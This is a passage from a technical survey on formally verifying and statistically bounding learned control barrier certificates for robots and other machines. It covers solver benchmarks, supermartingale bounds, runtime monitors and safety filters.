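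Linear bound propagation keeps the dependence on x. On this interval, [x]₊ ≤ 0.25 + 0.5x and [−x]₊ ≤ 0.25 − 0.5x. The x terms cancel in the sum, which leaves h ≥ 0.5, the exact answer. Splitting the interval at zero also gives 0.5, because one neuron is off in each half. Branch and bound automates the splitting by accepting every region where the bound is good enough and dividing the others.

The continuous-time condition also involves the network's gradient, multiplied by the equations of motion. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025) derive linear bounds on the gradient too. Within each region, they replace the equations of motion with a linear approximation that has a proved limit on its error. To bound products, they use McCormick's inequality. If x ≥ a and y ≥ c, then (x − a)(y − c) ≥ 0,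 so xy ≥ a·y + c·x − a·c, a lower bound that is linear in x and y.

Together these steps give a linear lower bound on the left-hand side of the CBF condition. The regions are simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so checking the corners covers the whole region. If the lower bound is too weak to prove the condition, an upper bound may prove that the condition fails. If neither bound gives a proof, the program cuts the simplex across its longest edge and tries again.

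Vertovec and colleagues compared this method with dReal on identical networks. Verifying two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. Verifying a network with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons took 145 seconds, while dReal timed out on it. Their slowest proof took 36 minutes and examined about three million regions, on a graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The networks were far larger than the ten-neuron barrier functions of 2020. Most of the gain is in network size, though, because the number of regions can still grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

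### Following the boundary through a ReLU network

For ReLU networks, the verifier can compute the score exactly instead of bounding it. Each on-off pattern of neurons corresponds to a flat-sided region of inputs where the network is a linear function, h(x) = w·x + b. A network with 20 neurons could have up to about a million patterns, but forward invariance depends only on the regions that the boundary h = 0 passes through.

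*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2026) proves that the certified set is forward invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary point in each of these regions, where f(x) is the velocity of the state. The condition leaves out regions that the boundary touches only at a corner or an edge. An earlier exact method also checked every combination of regions that meet at a point. If ten regions meet at one point, there are 1,023 combinations, but the new condition needs at most ten checks.

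Their algorithm starts with one state that has a positive score and one that has a negative score, and repeatedly halves the line between them until it finds a region that the boundary crosses. It then moves to each neighbouring region that the boundary enters, until it finds no new ones. The proof that this visits every relevant region assumes that the boundary is connected. For a robot that sets its velocity directly in a room with a pillar, the boundary has one part near the walls and another around the pillar, so the algorithm would need a starting point on each.

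In every region, an optimiser looks for a boundary point where w·f(x) is negative. One such point disproves the certificate. Finding none is a proof only for linear systems, so Ren and colleagues pass the region to the dReal solver when the system is nonlinear.

The tests covered 24 candidate networks on four systems with two to six state variables. The method verified 17 candidates and disproved seven. The earlier exact method could verify only five, and those results hold only if its optimiser found the true minima. The candidates are not a random sample of trained networks, so seven in 24 is not a failure rate for training. Run times rose steeply. On the six-variable system, verifying a network with two layers of eight neurons took six minutes, and verifying one with a single layer of 20 took five and a half hours. Disproving a network with two layers of 12 took more than eight and a half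 hours.

### Training on the counterexamples

In counterexample-guided training, a learner fits the network to a set of samples and passes it to a verifier. If the verifier finds counterexamples, which are states where the score is wrong, the learner adds them to the samples and trains again. This repeats until the verifier proves the score valid or a time limit expires. CRABS also trains on violations it finds, but a proof requires a verifier that finishes with no region left unresolved.

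In *Simultaneous Synthesis and Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Wang, Knoedler and colleagues (2024) applied the loop to an inverted pendulum with limited torque and a network of 36 neurons. Every 20 passes over the training data, a verifier divides the state space into boxes and computes bounds on the CBF conditions. It halves boxes that fail until they reach a minimum size. If a box of that size still fails, the verifier adds its centre to the training set. Some of these centres may satisfy the conditions, since a box can fail only because its bounds are loose. Adding them does little harm to training, but loose bounds also mean that a failed verification does not prove the score invalid.

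The verifier accepted the network after 240 passes, and the whole process took 20 minutes. A loop with the same training loss and an SMT solver ran for almost an hour and a half and reached its limit of 100 rounds without succeeding. The SMT loop took 1.34 seconds to produce each counterexample, compared with 0.004 seconds for the box method, which finds many at once.

Wang and colleagues also trained a barrier function with an existing method that has no verifier, and tested it on a grid of a million states. The function violated the condition at about 13 of them, or 0.0013 per cent. A test on 1,000 random states would miss violations this rare about 99 per cent of the time. The grid test did not show whether any of those 13 states would lead to a crash.

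A valid score can also be hard to prove valid. Zhao and colleagues found that a large margin in ḣ does not always help the solver. If the system moves fast but almost parallel to the boundary, ḣ can be large even though a small error in the estimated gradient would reverse its sign. They therefore added a loss term that depends on the angle between the motion and the boundary, not on the speed.

Another approach is to put the bounds into the training loss, as Kranzlmüller and colleagues did with their set-based loss. Their networks had only five to ten neurons per layer. The simplest network was enough for a linear system with four state variables, but failed within 10,000 training passes on a system whose equations contain an exponential. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) trains with bounds for systems with continuous random disturbances. It outperformed a method that trains first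 and verifies afterwards, but was still limited to five state variables.

### Docking a spacecraft

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applies a counterexample loop to a controller trained with reinforcement learning. The controller has to dock a small spacecraft with a larger one without exceeding a speed limit that becomes stricter as the two get closer. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities.

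The certificate V combines a barrier function with a Lyapunov function. It is at most β at every start state and at least α at every unsafe state, with α > β. Whenever the spacecraft is outside the goal and V ≤ β, the controller's action must lower V by at least ε. The spacecraft therefore cannot reach an unsafe state, and because V has a lower limit, it must eventually reach the goal. Since ε was set to 10⁻⁷, the proof allows ten million steps for each unit by which V has to fall. In simulation, however, most of the larger controllers docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

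After training an initial controller with reinforcement learning, Mandal and colleagues trained the controller and certificate together until the loss was zero, then passed both to Marabou, a verifier for neural networks. They added each counterexample to the training data along with several nearby states, so that the networks would not just memorise one point. The final proof therefore applies to the retrained controller, not the initial one.

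Two changes made the proofs feasible. The first, called filtering, sets V to a low constant at goal states and a high constant at unsafe states without using the network, so the network has fewer conditions to learn. CRABS builds conditions into the formula for its score for the same reason. Without filtering, only one of 25 runs produced a verified certificate within 12 hours, for the smallest starting region. With filtering, the loop succeeded for starting positions up to three metres from the target along each axis, though only in two of five runs at that size.

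Composing certificates extended the range further. A controller certified for a small starting region is the last stage. The controller before it starts from a larger region and only has to reach the goal or a state that the last stage's certificate covers. A switching rule runs the controllers in sequence. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres from the target along each axis and took about 5.7 hours to compute. That time counts only the fastest of five training runs at each stage, so the total computation was greater.

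### Proving an error bound on a value function

A learned value function can serve as a CBF if its errors are small enough everywhere. *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj et al., 2026) proves a bound on the error. The proof doesn't require knowing the exact value function, because that function solves a known equation, and a solver can bound how far the learned function is from satisfying that equation.

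In discrete time, if the two sides of a discounted Bellman equation differ by at most r at every state, the learned value is within r/(1 − γ) of the exact one. With γ = 0.99, proving r ≤ 0.001 limits the error to 0.1. In continuous time, Solanki and colleagues show that adding a constant ε to the solution shifts its equation by exactly λε, where λ is the discount rate, so a proved bound on the error in the equation gives a bound on the error in the value.

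Moving the threshold up and down by ε gives two sets, one inside the true reachable set and one containing it. The ordinary CBF proof provides no comparable outer set, so it shows that the certified states are viable but not how many viable states it leaves out.

Solanki and colleagues used an SMT solver to prove such a bound for a value function learned with reinforcement learning on a double integrator, a system that usually has just two state variables. States whose learned values lie within ε of the threshold remain undecided. With heavy discounting, these probably include many states from which the system takes a long time to reach the target.

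### What the proof takes as given

Most of these proofs start from equations of motion, and if those equations are wrong, the proof may not hold for the real machine. A solver would confirm the hand-written score d − v²/4 for a car whose brakes deliver 2 m/s². A car nine metres from the wall at 6 m/s has a score of zero and is certified, but if its brakes are worn and deliver only 1.8 m/s², it needs ten metres to stop.

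The equations need not be exact if their error has a known bound. Vertovec and colleagues' method can use either a limit on how fast the dynamics change or a neural network that represents the dynamics. If it uses a network, the proof applies only to the network unless a separate argument bounds how much the network differs from the machine. Other methods require the conditions to hold for every disturbance up to a given size, so the certificate remains valid under some errors in the dynamics.

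The verifier also needs a formula for the unsafe states, limits on the actions and a bounded region to search. Mandal and colleagues had to replace their curved speed limit with conservative straight-line approximations because Marabou works with piecewise-linear formulas. A camera-based score is harder to verify because identifying failures and predicting how images change over time usually require further learned models.

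The model and the machine can also differ in timing. A continuous-time proof assumes that the controller can adjust its action at every instant, but computers act at intervals. Wang and colleagues note that this limits their guarantee and describe the problem as open. The discrete-time proofs avoid this problem if their equations predict the state correctly at each step, but they do not cover what happens between steps.

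A programming error in an automatic network verifier could produce a false certificate. Linking the verifier's output to a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, would help guard against this, but *Vancomycert* describes that link as difficult to make.

### How large the verified systems are

The largest system with a proved neural barrier certificate as of late 2026 appears to be the network of 13,659 coupled oscillators in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. Training and proof together took 787 seconds on average and used 13,666 simulator queries. The method doesn't need the system's equations, but it does require knowing that the system is monotone, meaning a larger state or input never leads to a smaller next state. The unsafe set must also be closed upwards, meaning every state larger than an unsafe one is also unsafe.

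When the score falls as the state grows, each box can be checked using only two of its corners. The lowest corner has the highest score in the box, so if it is not certified, no state in the box is, and there is nothing more to check. Otherwise, it is enough to check that the next state from the highest corner is certified, because every other state in the box leads to a next state that is no larger.

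The oscillator problem is also simple for its dimension. The safe region is a single box in which every phase is between 0 and π/8, and each oscillator has its own control input. The unsafe region consists of one slab per oscillator, and each slab has one corner to check. These corner checks probably account for nearly all the queries, which outnumber the state variables by only seven. On the predator-prey model, a counterexample-guided baseline that did not use monotonicity failed to finish within 12 hours with three or more variables.

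Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the resulting bounds are often loose. The region around an obstacle is not closed upwards either, since a robot can move past it. Without monotonicity, the proofs described so far handle at most about a dozen state variables. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2025) handled the twelve-variable systems, using polynomials rather than networks as certificates.

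| Study | State variables | Neurons in the certificate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2020) | 2 | 10 | 5 to 15 seconds, proof only |
| Zhao and colleagues (2020) | 3 | 10 | 22 minutes and 1.7 hours, proof only |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | 36 | 20 minutes, with training |
| Mandal and colleagues | 4 | 60 per stage | 5.7 hours for five stages, with training |
| Ren and colleagues | 6 | 20 | 5.5 hours, proof only |

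The times are only a rough guide because the computers and problems differ. Still, Zhao and colleagues needed at least 80 times as long for their three-variable systems as for their two-variable ones, even though the certificates were the same size.

### The case for training without a proof

Researchers who train certificates without verifying them reply that the verified systems are small and their models idealised. Mandal and colleagues say this approach rests on the intuition that more data makes violations rarer. It has been applied to systems well beyond most of those that have been verified, such as the 16-variable F-16 simulation and the real drones of So and colleagues.

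The need for a proof can also affect the choice of controller. In preliminary simulations by Mandal and colleagues, a controller with two layers of 64 neurons docked safely in all 4,000 runs. They chose two layers of 20 for the counterexample loop, however, because they wanted the smallest networks for which the loop would finish in a reasonable time. An engineer who has to give up a better controller to obtain a proof about a simplified model may not end up with a safer machine.

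This is a good reason not to require a proof for every robot, but a low training loss is not equivalent to a proof. The car controller of Zhao and colleagues had zero loss and failed its check. The two-variable pendulum, which is small enough to verify in minutes, had violations that an ordinary test would almost certainly have missed. Adding data also helps slowly in high dimensions, as the grid calculation shows. A trial on the real car can reveal that the brakes are weaker than the equations assume, which a proof cannot do, so an engineer who can verify the score still has to test the machine. An engineer who cannot verify the score can use independent test runs to bound how often the policy fails, but that bound does not cover every state.

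## Bounding the probability of failure instead

On some machines no solver can prove safety at every state, because random disturbances can push the machine out of any safe region. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) gives an example with one state variable that must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the controller can pick any value, and standard normal noise is added to give the next state. The best choice is always zero, but the system still has about a 32 per cent chance of failing at each step, and only about 2 per cent of runs survive ten steps. No state is viable, so a score that had to hold for every possible next state could not certify any state as safe.

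For a system like this, or one known only through test data, the available guarantees are probabilistic. Papers on learned certificates use three kinds of probability, and 5 per cent means something different in each. The failure probability is the chance that a run of the machine reaches an unsafe state. The confidence of a sampled test is the chance that the test would expose a policy that fails too often. The false-alarm rate of a monitor is the chance that it raises an alarm when the certificate is still correct.

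### A score that does not rise on average

Let B be a score for which high values are bad. It is never negative, it is at least 1 at every unsafe state, and from every safe state its average at the next state is no higher than its present value:

E[B(s′)] ≤ B(s).

A supermartingale is a sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. With h = 1 − B, the supermartingale condition on B is the invariance condition on h with κ = 1, required to hold on average over the possible next states rather than for each one.

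By Ville's inequality, the probability that a run from s₀ ever fails is then at most B(s₀). If we freeze each run at the first unsafe state it reaches, B stops changing on that run, so the average of B over all possible runs is still at most B(s₀) after N steps. B is at least 1 on failed runs and at least 0 on the others, so the share of runs that have failed by then is at most B(s₀). This holds for every N, so it also bounds the probability of ever failing. A run that starts where B = 0.05 has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever failing.

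The limit can be far above the true probability of failure. In one test system from *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, the next state is c·x(1 − x²), where c is drawn uniformly between −1 and 2, and the system is safe while x is between −1 and 1. The score B = x² is valid because the average of c² is 1, which makes the average next score x²(1 − x²)², and this is at most x². From x = 0.4 the limit is 16 per cent. But the magnitude of x(1 − x²) never exceeds 0.385 in the safe range, so the next state is always between −0.77 and 0.77 and the system cannot fail.

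The smallest score that meets the three conditions is the true probability of ever failing. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) builds a filter on a probability of this kind. The filter computes Ψ(s), the probability that a reference controller keeps the machine safe for the next T steps, and in effect requires Ψ(s) − (1 − ε) to meet the invariance condition on average over the next state. If Ψ starts above 1 − ε, its average stays at or above 1 − ε at every later step. The theorem covers only one window of T steps at a time, so with ε at 5 per cent, a run of 20 windows could still fail much more than 5 per cent of the time.

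### How quickly PECTS's bound runs out

PECTS, Kaypak and colleagues' planner, requires E[h(s′)] ≥ κ·h(s) with κ = 0.95, so the score may fall by up to 5 per cent per step on average. A condition on the average does not make the certified set forward invariant. In the earlier example, where the score goes from 0.1 to either 0.3 or −0.1, the average stays at 0.1 but half of the runs leave the set at once. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper on this subject by So, Clark and Fan, *Almost-sure safety guarantees of stochastic zero-control barrier functions do not hold*, where "almost-sure" means with probability one.

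What the condition does give is a limit on the probability of leaving the certified set within K steps. Define

W = κ^K·h(s₀) − κ^(K−k)·h(sₖ) at step k.

W starts at zero and, because of the condition on h, does not rise on average. The margin m = κ^K·h(s₀) is the part of the starting score left after K steps of the fastest permitted decay. If the robot leaves the certified set, h is negative and W is above m. So the robot can leave only if noise alone raises W above m.

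Cosner and colleagues limit the chance of such a climb with Freedman's inequality, which uses the variance of the noise and the largest amount by which the score can fall below its average in one step. PECTS's score lies between −1 and 1, so this amount is at most 2, but with small noise a fall of 2 is absurdly pessimistic. Kaypak and colleagues replace it with a cut-off δ and add the probability that any step exceeds the cut-off. For Gaussian noise, the probability of leaving within K steps is at most

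T(m/δ, v/δ) + K·e^(−δ²/(2σ²)), where T(λ, ξ) = (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) · e^λ.

Here σ is an upper bound on the standard deviation of the score's noise at each step, v² = σ²(1 − κ^(2K))/(1 − κ²) is the variance accumulated over the run, and δ can be chosen to make the bound on the failure probability as low as possible.

For the simulated unicycle, the noise per step has a standard deviation of 0.0006 metres along each axis and 0.001 radians in heading. With a Lipschitz constant of 1, this gives σ ≈ 0.0013. The table assumes a starting score of 0.5 and compares three limits. The limit based on Ville's inequality, which Cosner and colleagues use as their baseline, is 1 − κ^K·h(s₀) for a score that never exceeds 1.

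| Limit on the probability of leaving | 25 steps (0.5 s) | 100 steps (2 s) | 1,000 steps (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ville's inequality | 0.86 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Freedman's inequality, largest fall 2 | 0.58 | 0.996 | 1 |
| Freedman's inequality with Gaussian tail | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.83 | 1 |

The Gaussian bound is very strong at 25 steps, where the margin m is 0.139 and the accumulated noise v is 0.004. At 100 steps, the margin is 0.003, which is less than the noise. No choice of δ could bring the bound below about 0.78 at that point, even without the added tail term. At 1,000 steps, the length of one episode of the circle task, κ^K is about 5 × 10⁻²³ and the bound is vacuous.

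Every robot has a failure probability of at most 1, so a bound of 1 is not evidence of danger. The calculation allows for a robot that loses 5 per cent of its score at every step and ends the episode at the edge of the certified set, where the slightest noise pushes it out. A real robot may spend most of the episode well inside the set. If an engineer could show that the score had recovered to at least 0.5 by the start of every 25-step window, the total probability of failure over the episode's 40 windows would be below 10⁻¹⁶, but the invariance condition alone does not show that the score recovers.

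A larger κ keeps the bound useful over more steps but restricts the robot more. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁶ with κ = 0.999 and below 10⁻¹⁶ with κ = 1. Suppose the score falls by 1 for every metre the robot moves towards an obstacle. At a score of 0.5, the robot can approach at up to 1.25 m/s with κ = 0.95, but only 0.025 m/s with κ = 0.999.

All these figures also hold only if the certified set contains no unsafe state and the real system, not just the learned model, meets the condition at every step. Cosner and colleagues point out that their version requires only limits on the noise distribution's variance and on the largest fall, not the exact distribution.

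### What a sampled test can promise

An engineer can bound the probability of failure from test runs, without a dynamics model. The engineer fixes the policy and the score, starts the machine many times independently under the conditions it will face in use, and counts a run as bad if it reaches an unsafe state or if the score breaks the invariance condition on any transition. If one per cent or more of all runs were bad, the chance of N good runs in a row would be at most 0.99^N, which is just under 0.1 per cent for N = 688. An engineer who sees 688 good runs can therefore claim, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that fewer than one per cent of runs are bad. Allowing one bad run raises the number of runs needed for the same claim to 920, and the engineer has to choose that rule in advance.

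The 99.9 per cent is the test's confidence level, not the robot's success rate. A policy that fails in one per cent of runs would pass the test by luck less than once in a thousand attempts. A policy that passes may still fail in almost one per cent of runs, and at that rate the chance of at least one failure in 100 runs is about 63 per cent.

Tests of this kind can be informative where the exit bound is vacuous. Kaypak and colleagues ran each of their five trained unicycle policies 200 times on the circle task without a violation. With 95 per cent confidence, each policy's failure rate is therefore at most about 1.5 per cent. Counting collisions does not involve the learned score, so a separate test is needed to show whether the score can be relied on as a warning or as part of a filter.

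The calculation changes if the same runs helped to choose the score, because training may have fitted the score to those runs in particular. The scenario approach corrects for this when fitting is a convex optimisation problem, one in which every local optimum is also global. If the fitted score satisfies the constraints from all N runs and has d adjustable parameters, N must be large enough that

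Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ δ, summed over i from 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N, ε is the permitted share of bad runs and δ, in this formula, is the permitted chance of a misleading test. For one per cent and 0.1 per cent, one parameter requires 688 runs and ten require about 2,260. Ten thousand parameters, a modest number for a neural network, would require more than a million. Training a neural network is not a convex problem either, so the theorem would not apply. It is much cheaper to train on one set of runs, freeze the score and test it on 688 new ones, which is enough for a network of any size.

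Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, keep the number of parameters small by compressing camera images into a short list of numbers with an autoencoder and using linear functions of that list as barriers. One barrier marks a cautious safe region and another a generous one. The method then generates states between the two, finds start states that lead there, and continues training the policy from those start states. "Probably" in the title refers to the confidence and "approximately" to the permitted share of failures.

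With 1,000 runs and δ = 0.1 per cent, this extra training lowered the upper limit on the probability of a violation from 41 to 18 per cent for a simulated four-legged robot, and from 48 to 15 per cent for a cart balancing a pole. The same amount of ordinary training left the limits at 45 and 43 per cent. The policies improved, but an 18 per cent limit is a weak safety guarantee. The reported limits may also be too low, because the simplified formula used to calculate them drops a term. With one parameter and no violations in 1,000 runs, the simplified formula gives a limit of zero, whereas the theorem gives 0.7 per cent.

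Every such guarantee assumes that deployment runs follow the same distribution as the test runs. This assumption is easy to break, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial. Tests on a dry warehouse floor are no evidence about a wet one, and updating the policy requires new test runs. The test runs also have to be independent, so 688 steps from one long run do not count as 688 runs.

### Checking the certificate while the machine runs

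A monitor collects evidence under the conditions the machine meets in operation. Two papers from October 2026 propose monitors for supermartingale certificates. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* does not assume a trained barrier is valid, because finite data leave gaps and the real machine may differ from the simulator. Its experiments also train with only one simulated successor per state, which introduces bias.

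In a random system, a single rise in B doesn't prove the certificate wrong, because the condition applies to B's average change. Both papers accumulate evidence by betting against the certificate. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot that moves towards a target in steps of 0.01 but slips back by the same distance with a probability of one quarter. Its distance to the target therefore falls by 0.005 per step on average, exactly as the certificate requires.

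Suppose the monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets half of what it has at every step. Under the scoring rule, a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. If the robot slips a quarter of the time, the average factor is exactly 1, so the expected profit is zero. On a slope where the robot slips half the time, the average factor is 1.125, and the money typically reaches 20 units after a little over 30 steps.

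The monitor raises an alarm when its money reaches 1/α, which is 20 units for α = 5 per cent. As long as the certificate holds, the money is never negative and does not rise on average, so Ville's inequality applies to it as well. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 is therefore at most one in twenty, however long the monitor runs, which is what "anytime-valid" means. The stake can change at each step, provided the monitor sets it before it observes the outcome.

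Giacobbe and colleagues also consider stakes that give more weight to recent observations and to nearby states. In their example the slope covers only part of the route, and losses on the flat sections could otherwise cancel the evidence from the slope. The robot can still reach its target after an alarm. If it slips 35 per cent of the time, it breaks the certificate's condition but still advances by 0.003 per step on average.

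The monitor for learned barriers multiplies its money by 1 + λ·(B(s′) − B(s)) at each step. The simplest stake, λ = 1/B(s), makes the money equal to the current score divided by the starting score. If the run starts at B = 0.05 and α is 5 per cent, the alarm sounds only when B reaches 1, and by then the machine may already be in an unsafe state. The adaptive version sets λ from recent changes in the score and stakes nothing while the trend is downward. Suppose B rises from 0.02 to 0.1, falls back and rises again. Under the simple rule, the money grows fivefold, returns to its starting value and grows fivefold again. A monitor that bet only during the rises would multiply its money by 25, enough to raise the alarm. The adaptive rule does somewhat worse than that because it takes a few steps to detect a rise.

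With the valid score B = x² from the test system above and α at 5 per cent, the adaptive monitor raised false alarms in at most 0.9 per cent of runs from any of 1,000 start states. In another test, added noise made a valid certificate invalid, and the monitor raised an alarm in 47 per cent of a million runs. The alarms were correct in that the proof no longer applied, but none of the runs left the safe region, so stopping them would have prevented no failures.

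The largest test used π₀.₅, a pre-trained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated robot arm. A state counted as unsafe if the arm left a box around its workspace. The experimenters trained one barrier for each of three tasks, using 20 fault-free runs and 120 constructed unsafe states per task. They then either rotated the arm's commands, in one case also adding a dead zone to the actuators, or pushed its hand with a constant force. An alarm made the arm stop and lock its brakes.

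With the monitor, the number of runs that left the workspace fell from 83 to 19 out of 180 runs with a fault. The monitor raised no alarms in 30 fault-free runs. The result of 19 comes from a threshold that starts low and rises during the run, which makes early alarms easier to trigger. The proved limit on false alarms with this threshold is about 27 per cent, not the nominal 10 per cent.

| Alarm threshold | Proved limit on false alarms | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
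|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 83 |
| Low at first | 27% | 19 |
| Constant | 10% | 40 |
| High at first | 10% | 65 |

These limits apply to each run separately, because the monitor starts every run with one unit of money. An operator who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm over 1,000 runs could allow 0.005 per cent for each, but the monitor would then have to reach 20,000 units instead of 20 before raising an alarm.

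Stopping the arm also does not help it complete its tasks. The faulty arm completed 12 of the 180 tasks without the monitor and 10 with it. When the experimenters used data from a few monitored runs to correct the commands, the arm completed 101 tasks and left the workspace once.

Most of the unsafe runs that the monitor failed to prevent became unsafe quickly. In some, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm. The limit on false alarms does not bound these missed failures, since a monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy it.

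## Filtering actions, training the limit into the policy, or doing without a learned score

A score protects a machine only if something, usually a safety filter, acts on it. In 2019, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues put such a filter around a policy that was still learning. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) write in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a safety filter serves both to guarantee safety and to guide learning by limiting the policies the learner can explore. Researchers still disagree about whether the filter should stay on after training and whether its score needs to be a neural network.

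### What the learner sees

Suppose the car is 10 m from the wall at 6 m/s, where the filter requires braking at 1.67 m/s² or more. The policy proposes accelerating at 3 m/s², and the filter brakes at 1.67 m/s² instead. The training log can record either action. If it records the braking, the learner has to estimate the value of its own proposal without any data on it. If it records the acceleration, the filter becomes part of the environment, in which choosing to accelerate at 3 m/s² results in braking at 1.67 m/s².

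Oh and colleagues take the second approach. The next state and reward depend on the action that the filter executes, but the learner credits them to the action it proposed. Every proposal below 1.67 m/s² therefore leads to the same next state and reward. An optimal policy for this environment may propose driving into the wall at every step, which does no harm while the filter is in place.

These ties can also slow learning, because an algorithm that follows the gradient of the value gets no signal where the outcome does not depend on the proposal. A penalty for each correction breaks the ties in favour of proposals the filter would accept, but changes the objective.

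### When filtering costs no reward

A common objection is that a filter limits how well the policy can eventually perform. Oh and colleagues prove that it does not, provided the filter is perfect. Let Ω be the largest failure-free set that some policy can keep forward invariant, whatever the random transitions do. For a system without randomness, this is the set of viable states. An action is safe at a state in Ω if every possible next state is also in Ω. A perfect filter φ(s, a) meets two conditions at every state in Ω:

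- φ(s, a) is a safe action, whatever the proposal a.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already safe.

The theorem also assumes that every episode starts in Ω, that rewards are bounded, and that the dynamics, rewards and filter do not change over time. Under these assumptions, the system never leaves Ω, even during training. A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary problems also converges on the filtered one, if its other requirements, such as enough exploration, still hold there. If the learned policy comes within ε of the best return in the filtered problem, the policy and filter together come within ε of the best return that any policy can achieve without ever risking failure.

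The last result follows from the two conditions. The filter executes any safe action the policy proposes and never executes an unsafe one. Choosing the best proposal is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action, so the filtered problem has the same Bellman equation and optimal value as the original problem restricted to safe actions. The optimal value does not depend on whether the filter replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action or with full braking, because the best policy can propose the best safe action itself.

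CBF filters usually fail the second condition. With half a second between decisions, the car at 10 m and 6 m/s stays viable if it brakes at 1.30 m/s² or more, but the filter with κ = 0.61 requires at least 1.72 m/s². The same argument then supports only a weaker result, that the policy and filter can approach the best return among policies that use only the actions the filter accepts. If a learned score certifies an irrecoverable state as safe, the first condition fails and the safety guarantee no longer holds.

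Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, with 72 observed variables in a goal-reaching task and 40 in a circle-following task. Since they could not compute a perfect filter, they used the reachability method of Fisac and colleagues to train a fallback policy and its value function. One filter used the learned value function. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could come to rest within 100 steps.

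Over five training runs per task, the simulating filter allowed no violations. The value-based filter, with the best of several thresholds that Oh and colleagues tried, allowed some violations, but fewer than ordinary SAC or CPO. The filtered policies ended with returns at least as high as the baselines. On the circle task, the simulating filter produced a clearly higher return than any other method.

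That advantage does not follow from the theorem, because the best safe policy cannot earn more reward than the best policy overall. The unfiltered learners had not found a policy as good. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the learner from exploring unproductive, unsafe behaviour. The violation counts exclude the two million simulated steps used to train the fallback policy, compared with 100,000 to 150,000 for each task policy.

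### When no action passes

A perfect filter always has a safe action to return, but a filter with a learned score may not. For example, training might produce the score d − v²/5 for the car, which overestimates how hard it can brake. At a distance of 8 m and a speed of 6 m/s, this score is 0.8, so the state is certified. But the continuous-time condition with α(h) = h then requires braking at 2.17 m/s², and the car can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so no action passes the filter.

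The filter's failure to find a solution also comes too late to serve as a warning. When the car is 8.5 m from the wall and moving at 6 m/s, the filter still finds a solution, braking at 1.96 m/s², but the car needs 9 m to stop and will hit the wall.

Engineers therefore need a fallback for when the search fails. CRABS executes the current policy's own action, and PECTS switches to its recovery mode. Neither choice is guaranteed to keep the machine safe if the score is wrong.

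### Scoring the action directly

*State-Action Control Barrier Functions* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the cases where the filter has no solution and the computation needed to search for one. An ordinary filter in discrete time has to evaluate h(f(s, a)) for many candidate actions, where f is the dynamics model. If h is a deep network and f is nonlinear, the acceptable actions can form a region of any shape. A solver may then stop at a poor local solution or take too long for real-time control.

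He et al. instead learn a score q(s, a) for each state-action pair, along with a set S of states that contains no failures. At every state in S, some action must have q(s, a) ≥ 0, and every such action must lead to a state in S. (Their paper uses the opposite sign.) For any CBF h, the function h(f(s, a)) meets these conditions, so state-action scores are at least as general as CBFs.

The computational saving comes from choosing a simple form for q as a function of the action:

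q(s, a) = c(s) + b(s)·a − aᵀM(s)a.

Three networks compute the number c, the vector b and the matrix M from the state. M is positive semidefinite, so the last term can only lower the score. The networks can be complicated, but they run only once per decision. The filter then finds the action nearest to the proposal for which the score, a downward-curving quadratic in the action, is zero or more. This problem is convex, so solvers handle it quickly and cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Like the Q-value filter of Tan and colleagues, this filter needs no dynamics model while it runs.

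Because of the quadratic form, a filter that accepts two actions must also accept every action between them. If a car can safely swerve left or right around a pillar but cannot go straight, the filter must reject one of the two swerves. He et al. tolerate a larger approximation error in exchange for speed.

Their training method requires the equations of motion. It starts from a small certified set around the resting position, where linearised equations give a simple quadratic CBF. To score any other state, an optimiser looks for k actions that keep the system within its limits and leave it in the small set. The score is the smallest margin along the best such path. A larger k never shrinks the certified set. The networks then learn by regression to predict the score of the state each action leads to.

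The test system was a pendulum between elastic walls, with two state variables, one torque input and k = 7. The training data came from a grid of 64,000 state-action pairs, with 40 values per axis. A grid like this would be impractical for a machine with many more state variables.

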